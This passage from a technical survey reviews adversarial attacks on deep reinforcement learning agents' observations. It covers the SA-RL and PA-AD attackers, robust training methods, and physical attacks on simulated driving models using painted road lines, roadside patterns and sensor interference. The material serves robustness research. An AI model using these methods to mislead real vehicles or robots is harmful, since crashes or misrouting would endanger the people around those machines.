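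McMahan and colleagues treat the defender's problem as a game in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker responds with the best attack on it. Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, and remains so if both sides must be memoryless. The difficulty comes from the false observations. If the attacker can alter only states, actions and rewards, and the agent always sees its true state, the defender can compute an optimal policy against a purely hostile attacker in polynomial time, again provided the number of possible rewards is finite.

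### Equilibria when both sides remember

Zhang and colleagues left open whether an agent with memory could always be best from every starting state. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) used the same three states to prove that it can't. To earn anything from state 1 when the reports are true, the agent must at some point move after a series of reports of "state 1". If the agent starts in state 3, an attacker can send the same series, and memory can't help the agent tell the two cases apart. The agent stays until that point, as it should, and then moves and loses reward.

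If the probabilities of the starting states are known, an equilibrium does exist, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Kaplowitz and colleagues give the first algorithm that approximates one for players with memory. It splits each step in two, so that the attacker first chooses a report and then the agent acts. This turns the SA-MDP into a type of game for which a solver already existed. The solver keeps lower and upper bounds on the game's value and tightens them until they differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

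Memory can leave the agent worse off when the attacker has it too. In a two-step test game, the agent's value was 0.25 when both sides were memoryless and 0 when both had memory. The agent's first action determines which pair of states can follow, and one state belongs to both pairs. A memoryless attacker must misreport that shared state the same way whichever action came first, but an attacker who remembers the action can choose the report that makes the two states in that pair hardest to tell apart.

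In a version of Freeway shortened to 12 decisions, memory cut the agent's loss from the attack by more than half. The value was 0.857 without an attacker, 0.817 when both sides could remember and 0.759 when neither could. The memoryless figure comes from an approximate method, which may account for part of the gap. From the normal start, the agent could play optimally by following a fixed sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. To make the game attackable, Kaplowitz and colleagues searched for two starting screens similar enough for the attacker to pass one off as the other, with a budget equivalent to 2.7 brightness steps per pixel.

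Freeway took two seconds to solve because many of its situations could be merged. On randomly generated games with four actions, every two additional steps multiplied the time by about 20 to 30, and a game of ten steps took 2,200 seconds on one processor core. If the time kept growing by a factor of 25 for every two steps, a game of 20 steps would take almost 700 years.

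## From 2021: attackers trained by reinforcement learning

If finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is a decision problem, an attacker can tackle it with the methods used to train the victim. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second neural network to output perturbations, rewarding it when the victim lost reward. They called this the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the theoretical optimum. Later papers call it SA-RL.

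### SA-RL step by step

The attacker is a network $\nu_\phi$ with adjustable weights $\phi$. Training repeats five steps:

1. The attacker reads the true state $s_t$ and samples a perturbation $\Delta_t$ from $\nu_\phi(\cdot\mid s_t)$.
2. A clipping step cuts each component of $\Delta_t$ to between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, which gives the false observation $\hat s_t$.
3. The victim acts on $\hat s_t$. The environment moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and pays the victim a reward $r_t$.
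4. The attacker stores $(s_t,\Delta_t,-r_t,s_{t+1})$.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO adjusts $\phi$ so that perturbations followed by low victim returns become more likely.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but it has to run the victim for a long time and see its rewards. This lets it learn about delayed effects that MinQ would miss. For example, the attacker gets credit for a perturbation that doesn't reduce the victim's reward immediately but leaves the victim off balance ten steps later.

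Zhang and colleagues compared SA-RL with five other attacks on robots controlled by PPO policies. For the snooping attack, they recorded 100 episodes, trained an imitator on the victim's actions and ran MAD on the imitator. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Noise | Victim's critic | MAD | Snooping | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
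| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |

The difference is clearest on Ant and HalfCheetah, which earn reward for moving forward. They almost stop under RS, but under SA-RL they move backwards, so their return is negative. An attack that looks one step ahead would be unlikely to make them run backwards, because that takes a long series of coordinated wrong movements.

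On the walker, SA-RL's lead over RS is only about two standard errors. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers per victim with different settings and reported the strongest, whereas the RS results are the best of 30 trained critics. Some of the smaller leads may come from this larger search for SA-RL attackers.

### Why SA-RL fails on images

The attacker outputs 17 numbers against the walker but up to 28,224 against an Atari agent, because it has to output a whole image. It must learn by trial and error which combinations harm the agent. Its first attempts are essentially random noise, which has almost no effect on these agents at small perturbation budgets. Nearly every attempt then earns the same reward, so the attacker has little to learn from.

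Sun and colleagues found this pattern in all 13 of their Atari tests. They trained each SA-RL attacker for five or ten million frames, about as long as the victims had trained, and none did clearly more damage than noise. A DQN agent that scored 21 in Pong without an attack still scored 20 under SA-RL.

Russo and Proutiere made the learning problem much smaller by reducing the screen to a small set of features and training the attacker on those. In Pong, these could be the positions of the ball and paddles. Sun and colleagues object that someone has to know which features matter, and that such features can be hard to obtain for real tasks.

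### PA-AD: choose the behaviour first

Sun and colleagues shrank the problem differently, by searching over changes to the victim's action probabilities rather than over pixels. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so there are far fewer probabilities than pixels to change. Their attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), has one part that learns and another that calculates.

The learning part, the director, reads the true state and outputs a direction $d$ in which to push the victim's action probabilities. In Pong, $d$ has six numbers, one per action. They add up to zero, because any probability that one action gains must come from the others. The calculating part, the actor, then looks for the false observation that pushes the victim as far as possible in that direction. (This actor is unrelated to the one in actor-critic training.) If $\pi(s)$ is the list of action probabilities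 in state $s$, the actor solves

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big(\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\big)^\top d=\lVert\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert .$$

The constraint holds only when the change in probabilities points exactly along $d$. The victim acts on $\hat s$, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward and learns from it as in SA-RL.

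A victim such as DQN always takes its highest-rated action, so the director simply names a target action $a$. The actor then maximises

$$\pi(a\mid\hat s)-\max_{b\neq a}\pi(b\mid\hat s),$$

where $\pi$ is again a softmax of the Q-values. This is an ordinary targeted attack, like the Carlini-Wagner attack with a fixed budget. For robots, the director names a set of torques and the actor brings the victim's output as close to them as it can. The price of this division of labour is access. PA-AD needs gradients through the victim, while SA-RL doesn't. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the weights could run PA-AD on a surrogate, but they didn't test this.

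### Why the actor pushes as far as it can

The director picks only a direction. Sun and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to pick a distance as well, because some push of the maximum size always does at least as much harm as any smaller one.

Suppose an attack changes the victim's behaviour in only one state $s$, and moves its probabilities by $\theta d$. Let $N(\theta)$ be the expected number of visits to $s$ under the changed behaviour, with later visits discounted. The value then changes by

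$$V_\theta-V_0=\theta\,N(\theta)\sum_a d_a\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

The sum doesn't depend on $\theta$, and $\theta N(\theta)$ only grows as $\theta$ grows. So if a small push in direction $d$ lowers the return, a larger push in the same direction lowers it further. For example, if a victim moves up with probability 0.7 and the attacker can change this to anything from 0.4 to 0.9, at least one of 0.4 and 0.9 gives the lowest return the attacker can achieve.

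Applying this state by state gives the general theorem. Among the policies that the attacker can produce within its budget, the outermost boundary consists of those that it can't push any further from the original policy in the same direction, in any state. At least one worst-case policy always lies on this boundary, so the attacker can search only there without excluding the strongest attack.

MAD also pushes the victim as far as possible, but PA-AD's director learns from the victim's returns which direction does harm.

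The argument applies to probabilities but not to torques, since a robot might fall at a medium torque and recover at a large one. The version for robots doesn't depend on this argument, because its director can set any torque as the target.

### What the practical version gives up

For victims that sample their actions, the exact constraint is hard to satisfy. Sun and colleagues replace it with a term that rewards alignment:

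$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \lVert\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\rVert+\lambda\cos\big(\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s),\,d\big).$$

The actor may now deviate slightly from the given direction to change the policy more, so the optimality proof no longer applies. Varying the weight $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 had little effect in the tests, with the attacked return staying between −18 and −20 in Pong and between 14 and 21 in Boxing. Victims with deterministic policies don't need this relaxation. But with or without it, the actor normally takes a single FGSM step, which may miss the best perturbation.

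Sun and colleagues argue that these approximations weaken an attack less than SA-RL's difficulty in exploring does. Their results on mountain car support this. The lowest possible return is −200, and PA-AD brought a DQN agent down to −199.45, while SA-RL reached only −128 after the same amount of training. The task has only two inputs, so SA-RL's output is small, and output size is therefore not its only problem. Rewards in this task are sparse, and an attacker that tries small, ineffective perturbations learns slowly. PA-AD shifts the victim's policy as far as the perturbation limit allows from the first step, so even an untrained director does about as much harm as MAD.

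### Atari results and the rounding problem

The table shows eight of the 13 Atari tests, with returns averaged over 1,000 episodes. The fifth column gives the lowest return under MinBest, MinBest with momentum, MinQ or MAD. (MinQ needs Q-values, so it applies only to DQN.)

| Victim and game | Budget in 8-bit steps | No attack | SA-RL | Best gradient attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.05 | 21 | 20 | −14 | −21 |
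| DQN, Freeway | 0.08 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.13 | 46,278 | 43,615 | 5,765 | 0 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.13 | 10,650 | 8,152 | 2,337 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.13 | 20 | 20 | −11 | −13 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.13 | 356 | 353 | 74 | 44 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.51 | 34,367 | 36,550 | 5,410 | 2,773 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 1.28 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 46 | 4 |

Victims' returns were lowest under PA-AD in all 13 tests, although in some, such as DQN Seaquest, the difference from the next strongest attack is too small to be meaningful. PA-AD used only one iteration, while three of the four gradient attacks used ten, so its advantage comes from choosing better targets rather than from searching more thoroughly for each perturbation.

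Rounding to 8 bits would erase the perturbation in 11 of the 13 tests, including Pong at 0.0002. The exceptions are the A2C agents in RoadRunner and Seaquest. In RoadRunner, the perturbation would remain only because its budget of 0.51 of a step rounds up to a whole step, which nearly doubles it.

A separate test in BankHeist limited pixel changes to whole steps of 1/255. An ordinary A2C agent earned 1,228 points without an attack. At 1/255, it earned 972 under MinBest, 1,132 under SA-RL and 436 under PA-AD. At 3/255, it earned 697, 928 and 284, respectively. PA-AD's advantage against A2C therefore doesn't depend on changes too small to store. Against ordinary DQN agents, PA-AD adds little at this scale because plain PGD already reduces their returns to almost nothing at 1/255.

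### Robot results

On the four PPO-controlled robots, with the same budgets as before, PA-AD cut the return to 160 on Hopper, 804 on the walker and −2,580 on Ant, all lower than under SA-RL. SA-RL was stronger only on HalfCheetah, where it cut the return to −660, compared with −356 under PA-AD. Ant has 111 inputs and eight torques, so working with actions makes the problem much smaller. HalfCheetah has only 17 inputs, which leaves PA-AD less to gain, and PA-AD's single gradient step may weaken the attack. That can't be the whole explanation, since the walker also has 17 inputs and PA-AD beat SA-RL there.

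SA-RL also needs more luck and tuning than PA-AD. Sun and colleagues trained attackers against the walker using 216 combinations of settings for each method. Only one SA-RL attacker brought the return below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the normal 4,472. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought it below 2,000, and half of those brought it below 1,000. Someone who trained a single SA-RL attacker with typical settings would probably have concluded that this walker was robust.

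### Copying the worst possible agent

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps the learning and the perturbing entirely separate. In the first stage, the attacker trains its own agent in the environment to earn as little reward as possible. In the second, it uses PGD to make the victim behave like this deceptive agent $\pi^-$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)\,\big\|\,\pi^-(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

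where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first distribution over actions is from the second.

The paper treats every attack as a function from true to false observations and sorts earlier attacks by the functions they can produce. The first group pushes the victim away from its preferred action at every step, the second does so only at selected steps, and the third aims for particular actions. A small grid example shows why the first group can miss the worst case. The victim's best route and the route to the worst cell both go right at the same junction, so an attack that always discourages the preferred action steers the victim away from the worst cell.

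MinQ assumes that the victim acts normally after the current step, whereas this attack assumes that the victim will keep behaving like the worst possible agent. The second assumption may be just as wrong when the budget is small, because the deceptive agent learns without any limit on its actions and the victim may be unable to copy it. PA-AD's director avoids this problem by learning from what the victim actually does within the budget.

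On robots, the two-stage attack was stronger than SA-RL in three of four cases. It reached −841 on Ant, where SA-RL reached −493, and it also did better on Hopper (112 against 637) and the walker (−30 against 880). SA-RL was again stronger on HalfCheetah, with −658 against −315. The walker's budget here was 0.15, three times what Zhang and colleagues used. The two-stage results are more typical because they are the median of five deceptive agents rather than the best of many attackers.

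In Atari games, the attack cut a DQN agent's return from 509 to 0 in Space Invaders and from 9,402 to 14 in Qbert. The best of the other attacks left returns of 80 and 158, respectively. These averages cover only five episodes. The Space Invaders agent was already fragile, since noise of the same size lowered its return to 217.

### What stronger attackers revealed about robust agents

Zhang and colleagues retested agents trained under the critic-based attack of Pattanaik and colleagues. On Hopper, the trained agent had a higher return than an ordinary agent under the RS attack (1,219 compared with 794) but a lower one under SA-RL (291 compared with 636). The same reversal occurred on the walker, so training against a weak attack had made the agents look more robust under RS but left them more vulnerable to SA-RL, a stronger attack.

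PA-AD similarly made later defences look less robust. The table covers three kinds of robustly trained agent. SA-PPO trains with a smoothness penalty. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), in the version tested here, combines such a penalty with memory and trains the agent against an SA-RL attacker. PA-ATLA replaces the SA-RL attacker with a PA-AD one.

| Robot | Agent | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
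|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
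| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The Ant agent trained with SA-PPO kept more than half of its normal return under the SA-RL attack, but walked backwards under PA-AD with the same perturbation budget. The Ant agent trained with ATLA did better against PA-AD but still lost 96 per cent of its normal return.

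PA-ATLA has the highest worst result on every robot, but its Hopper scores show a limit of this kind of training. The agent earned 2,521 under PA-AD, the attack it had trained against, and 1,529 under SA-RL. An evaluation that used only the training attack would have overrated it by about 1,000 points.

Several Atari agents were much more robust. Sun and colleagues gave every attack 30 steps of PGD. The SA-DQN agent, which has a smoothness penalty, kept its full score of 1,237 in BankHeist at 1/255. An A3C agent trained with the method of Oikarinen and colleagues kept 29,768 of its 30,854 points in RoadRunner at 3/255. In the same game, the score of a DQN agent trained with that method fell from 39,102 to 9,808 under MinBest and to 1,366 under PA-AD. Having only a few discrete actions probably helps some Atari agents resist attacks that robots don't. The test conditions were also easier than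 usual, since these agents saw single screens and SA-DQN chose among at most six actions.

### Attackers that are too strong to train against

Strong attackers are useful for testing agents, but training against them can work badly. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained agents directly for the highest return under the strongest attacker. The agents became less sensitive to attacks but much less capable. On HalfCheetah, their return without an attack was 1,412, compared with 5,048 for ordinary training. The researchers argue that a very strong attacker makes most changes to the policy look bad, so training gets stuck at cautious behaviour with a low return.

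They then changed the training attacker's objective from minimising the victim's return to maximising the change in the victim's action distribution, much as MAD does. Training against this weaker attacker raised the return without an attack by 75 to 156 per cent across the four robots, and the lowest return under attack by 4 to 209 per cent.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, vary the attack's strength from state to state. They use the example of a narrow bridge. In open terrain, an agent can recover even if the attacker hides nearly everything from it. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing impossible, and an agent that can never cross has nothing to learn from. Their attacks must leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the achievable return within reach:

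$$Q^*_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^*_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

Each $Q^*$ is the return of an agent that has adapted perfectly to the given conditions. If that return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, an attack with $\alpha=0.3$ must still allow such an agent a return of at least 44.

In practice, one component picks the direction of the perturbation and another picks its size. A trained critic estimates the agent's expected return at each size, and the attacker uses these estimates to determine how large the perturbation can be. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the resulting agents withstood a wider range of attack strengths than agents trained with a fixed or random budget and kept their normal performance.

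If the worst attack would remove all reward everywhere, a reward-preserving attack leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The agent then learns to recover from false observations but has no reason to prefer a safer route. Schott and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the maximum budget so that the worst case differs between safe and dangerous places. Because these attacks are deliberately weaker than the worst case, they are useful for training but can't measure an agent's worst-case performance.

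### Why a trained attacker gives only an upper bound

The worst-case return is the minimum over all attackers within the budget. An evaluation tries only some of them, $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_k$, so

$$\min_{\nu}V_{\pi,\nu}\ \le\ \min_{i\le k}V_{\pi,\nu_i}.$$

Papers report the right-hand side. A successful attack proves that the agent is weak, but an attack may fail either because the agent is robust or because the attacker was poorly trained.

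The second possibility is common. The best possible SA-RL attacker would be at least as strong as RS, since RS is one of the attacks available to it. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' full results, RS did more damage than the best SA-RL attacker they trained on five of 28 agents. All five were on the walker or HalfCheetah, and four had trained with an attacker. In those cases, 100 or more training runs had not produced an attack as strong as RS.

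In December 2025, Li and colleagues ran six attacks on 20 agents, covering five training methods on each of four robots. PA-AD was the strongest on ten agents, SA-RL on seven and RS on three. The ranking of attacks can differ even between agents trained with the same method on the same robot. On an ordinary PPO agent for Hopper, Li and colleagues measured returns of 79 under SA-RL and 823 under PA-AD, while Sun and colleagues had measured 636 and 160 on another such agent. For SA-PPO on Ant, the lowest return was 2,355 in Li and colleagues' tests and −1,296 in Sun and colleagues'. The scores alone don't show whether the newer agent is much more robust or its attackers were trained less well.

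A reported number can also be slightly lower than the true average return under the chosen attacker, because the lowest of 100 noisy averages, each over 50 episodes, tends to be low partly by chance. On the walker, this could account for up to about 200 points if all the attackers were equally strong. Rerunning the chosen attacker on fresh episodes would remove this bias.

Agents with memory need attackers that take the memory into account. For an agent that relies on past observations, the true state alone doesn't determine how it will respond to a false one. Zhang and colleagues accordingly gave the attacker an LSTM whenever the victim had one. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, went further in a study from November 2026. Their defender keeps a list $M$ of the true states consistent with everything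 it has observed and done. It chooses the action whose worst value over that list is highest:

$$\arg\max_a\ \min_{m\in M\cap B(\hat s)}Q(m,a).$$

They froze each trained defender and trained DQN attackers against it in two grid worlds and cart-pole. Some attackers could read the list itself. Most of the protection came from this rule for choosing actions, and little came from learning the Q-values under attack. With the ordinary rule, agents that had trained on attacked observations but learned ordinary Q-values did about as well as agents without such training. The rule adds computation to every decision, and in one of the grid worlds it made the agent too cautious when nobody was attacking.

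Only a proof can give a lower bound on an agent's score under the worst possible attack. For SA-DQN, proofs show that perturbations of up to 1/255 cannot change the agent's action in all tested states in Pong and Freeway and more than 98 per cent of those in BankHeist, which is consistent with PA-AD's failure in BankHeist. In RoadRunner, the proofs cover only about 47 per cent of states. PA-AD lowered that agent's score from 46,440 to 38,652, but a better attacker could still lower it much further.

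## From 2019: attacks on vehicles and robots

Most of the attacks described so far write a false observation into the victim's input at every attacked step. On a car or a robot arm, this requires breaking into the machine. From 2019, researchers tested attacks from outside the machine, using paint on a road, a printed picture near a robot or interference aimed at a sensor.

### What a physical attacker loses and gains

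An attacker outside the machine has to fix the pattern in advance. FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each observation, but a printed or painted pattern stays the same while the victim approaches and drives past it. Its distance from the camera, viewing angle and lighting all change during that time, and the printer and the camera both alter its colours. The attacker also doesn't see the true state when the pattern takes effect, so it can't choose a harmful action to suit the situation the way PA-AD's director does.

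The usual answer is to optimise one pattern over many views. The attacker collects images $s$ of the scene, draws random transformations $T$ that shift, rotate or tilt the pattern $p$, and looks for

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,T}\big[J\big(s\oplus T(p)\big)\big],$$

where $s\oplus T(p)$ is the image with the transformed pattern pasted in and $J$ measures the harm to the victim's decision. A single pattern can't beat a pattern made for each view, since

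$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,T}\big[J\big(s\oplus T(p)\big)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{s,T}\Big[\max_{p}J\big(s\oplus T(p)\big)\Big].$$

The difference between the two sides is the price of fixing the pattern in advance.

In return, the attacker no longer has to keep the change to each pixel small. Suppose a patch covers 5 per cent of an image and changes its pixels by half the brightness range on average. The total change is about six times that of a perturbation that moves every pixel by one brightness step. Rounding to 8 bits doesn't remove such large changes to individual pixels, but a person can see them.

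### Perturbations computed in advance

An attacker who can write to the camera feed still has to alter it in real time. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured the time available against a DQN agent playing Pong. An Atari console produces a screen every 17 milliseconds, and subtracting the agent's response time leaves the attacker 16.3 milliseconds. This is shorter than the 67 milliseconds between the agent's decisions because the attacker has to alter each screen as it arrives.

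"Real-Time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies" tests a universal perturbation that the attacker computes before the game and adds to every observation. The attacker records one episode, keeps the states in which the victim's preferences between actions are stronger than average, and searches for a perturbation that changes the action in at least 95 per cent of them. The attacker needs the victim's weights for this search. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four frames in the input, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. The paper also adapts a perturbation that Xiao and colleagues had tested on a driving simulator, so that the attacker computes it once instead of in every episode.

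The table gives times for the DQN agent in Pong and average returns over ten episodes at a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. Without an attack, the returns were 21 in Pong and 34 in Freeway.

| Attack | Preparation | Time needed during play | Return in Pong | Return in Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 1.3 ms per input | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues' method | None | 5.3 s per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
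| The same, computed once | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per input | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms per input | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms per input | −19.8 | 4.0 |

FGSM was fast enough, but Tekgul and Marchal object that it needs all four screens before it can compute a perturbation, and must then rewrite the three already in the agent's memory. UAP-O avoids this problem, but UAP-S does so only if the agent uses each screen for a single decision, and Atari agents usually use each screen for four.

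Fixing the perturbation in advance weakened the attack only slightly in these games. At a perturbation size of 0.01, every attack compared ruined the agents' performance, except for that of a PPO agent in Freeway. Atari screens are very similar from one game to the next, which favours a fixed pattern.

The attacks needed budgets of about 0.2 to be effective on the walker and Humanoid, four times what the RS attack had needed on a PPO walker. Much of the difference probably comes from the objective, since Tekgul and Marchal minimised the critic's estimate of the state's value, an approach that had already proved weak on the walker.

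A constant perturbation also got past Visual Foresight, a defence that stopped FGSM. Visual Foresight predicts the current screen from earlier ones and uses the prediction instead when the observed screen leads to a suspiciously different action. In Pong, with a perturbation size of 0.01, the defended agent scored the full 21 under FGSM but only about 0.5 under the two UAP attacks. The constant pattern is also present in the earlier screens, so it may carry over into the prediction. A DQN agent trained with a smoothness penalty kept its full score under all the attacks at 0.01, but lost almost every point at 0.02.

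### Lines painted on a simulated road

These perturbations still cover the whole image, so the attacker needs access to the camera feed. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor and He (2019) removed that requirement by painting black lines on the road in CARLA, a driving simulator. They called these the first end-to-end attacks on autonomous driving in simulation, meaning that they followed the effects of the altered scene through to the car's movements. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) extended the study later that year.

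The simulator came with two trained driving models that steer from a front camera. One learned by imitating human driving and the other by reinforcement learning with A3C. The attacker chooses the position and angle of one or two lines, runs the simulation and scores the result. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients or weights, but each run takes 20 to 40 seconds, and trying every combination for two independent lines would have taken about 45 days. Boloor and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next pattern to try.

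They compared several ways of scoring a pattern. The simplest adds up the steering angles, with right positive and left negative. Another adds up the absolute differences from the steering angles on a clean road. The table shows the outcomes of 600 optimised runs for each manoeuvre. A run can count in several columns, because a car that hits something has usually crossed a lane first.

| Manoeuvre | Score | No violation | Wrong lane | Off the road | Collision |
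|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | Sum of angles | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Left bend | Absolute differences | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road | Sum of angles | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road | Absolute differences | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right bend | Sum of angles | 72.2% | 24.5% | 13.8% | 9.5% |
| Right bend | Absolute differences | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

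The sum works badly as an objective because the imitation-trained driver corrects itself. If it swerves left and then steers back right, the two movements cancel out in the sum, even if the car has already left its lane. As with the walker, whether the victim looked robust depended on the choice of objective.

The search concentrates on patterns similar to those that have already worked, and it scores each on a single run, so the percentages don't measure how likely a line on the road is to cause a crash. A pattern that worked once might fail at another speed or in different light.

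In a simpler test that tried lines on a fixed grid, the attacks did more damage to the reinforcement-trained driver than to the imitation-trained one. The reinforcement-trained driver also did worse on unfamiliar roads without an attack, so this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces more fragile drivers.

Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a different route through a junction without breaking any traffic rule, and succeeded for five of the six possible changes of route. For four of these changes, between 14 and 26 per cent of the patterns they tried worked. Only 1.4 per cent made the car turn left instead of right, and none made it turn left instead of driving straight on. As in Pong and on the robot arms, making the victim behave in a chosen way was harder than making it perform badly.

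To find out why the painted lines work, Boloor and colleagues traced the imitation-trained network's strongest internal responses back to the parts of the image that caused them. In a right bend on a clean road, these were the yellow centre lines, and the network steered right (+0.58). With the painted lines added, the strongest responses came from those lines, and the network steered left (−0.18). It steered left by a similar amount (−0.24) in a left bend, where the strongest responses came from the kerb. Boloor and colleagues suggest, based on this one example, that the network responded to the painted lines as if they were a kerb. If so, the attack is similar to the false ball in Pong, which also resembled something the policy had good reason to react to.

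### A pattern that steers a reinforcement-trained driver

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021), Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer a car to a chosen target state, as Lin and colleagues had done in the enchanting attack. They used a fixed pattern beside the track instead of a new perturbation at each step. The attack required the weights of the driving policy, which was trained with reinforcement learning in CarRacing, a simple simulation with a top-down view of the car and track.

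The pattern, 25 by 30 pixels, moves through the victim's view as the car moves, and the car's movement depends on how the victim reacts to the pattern. The attacker therefore has to optimise over the whole drive. At each step the method calculates where the pattern appears on the screen, obtains the victim's action and predicts the next view with a learned model of the environment. The objective is

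$$\min_{\lVert p\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert o_t-o_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $o_t$ is the view without the pattern and $o_{\text{target}}$ is the view from the chosen position. Every step of the chain has a gradient, so the error at the end can adjust the pattern.

Over 25 steps, the car roughly reached the target position but not the target orientation on a straight road, in a left turn and in a right turn. On the straight, the target was completely off the road, and the car ended up partly off it. The attack reduced the reward by 18, 32 and 32 per cent in the three cases, compared with 0, 0 and 11 per cent for random patterns.

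The pattern had to be very conspicuous. The main tests allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.9 of the brightness range. At 0.1, the pattern changed the car's actions no more than a random one did. Extending the attack from 25 to 30 steps made it less accurate, because the pattern left the car's view before the end. Moving the pattern closer to the track did not weaken the attack, but moving it partly out of view did.

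Buddareddygari and colleagues suggest that a roadside billboard could work in the same way. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it used a view from above, in which a pattern's shape and size stay nearly constant. A car's own camera would see a billboard at a steep angle and at a quickly changing size. They also computed each pattern for one stretch of track and one starting position.

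### Interference with sensors

An attacker can also disturb a sensor without placing anything in the scene. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) combined this idea with the timed attacks of 2017 in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their interference set the whole observation to zero, blurred it with a Gaussian filter, or added an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.3.

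The tests used DQN and A3C agents in three simulated tasks. One agent moved a robot arm, one collected some objects while avoiding others, and one drove a simulated Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled vehicle.

The table gives average rewards across the three forms of interference. "Preference gap" is the timing rule of Lin and colleagues. The weighted version also accounts for how each action has performed so far. The black-box attacker sees only states and rewards, and learns when to interfere by trial and error.

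| Task | Victim | No interference | Random timing | Preference gap | Weighted version | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Robot arm | A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Collecting objects | DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Collecting objects | A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Donkey Car | DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
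| Donkey Car | A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Timed interference did far more damage than random interference. However, Yang and colleagues limited the random attacks to 40 per episode and didn't report how many steps the timed attacks disturbed, so some of the difference may come from the timed attacks being more frequent. Averaging over the three forms of interference also hides how much damage blanking a sensor does on its own. That result matters most outside a simulator, because a jammer might blank a sensor, while adding an exact FGSM pattern requires control over individual readings.

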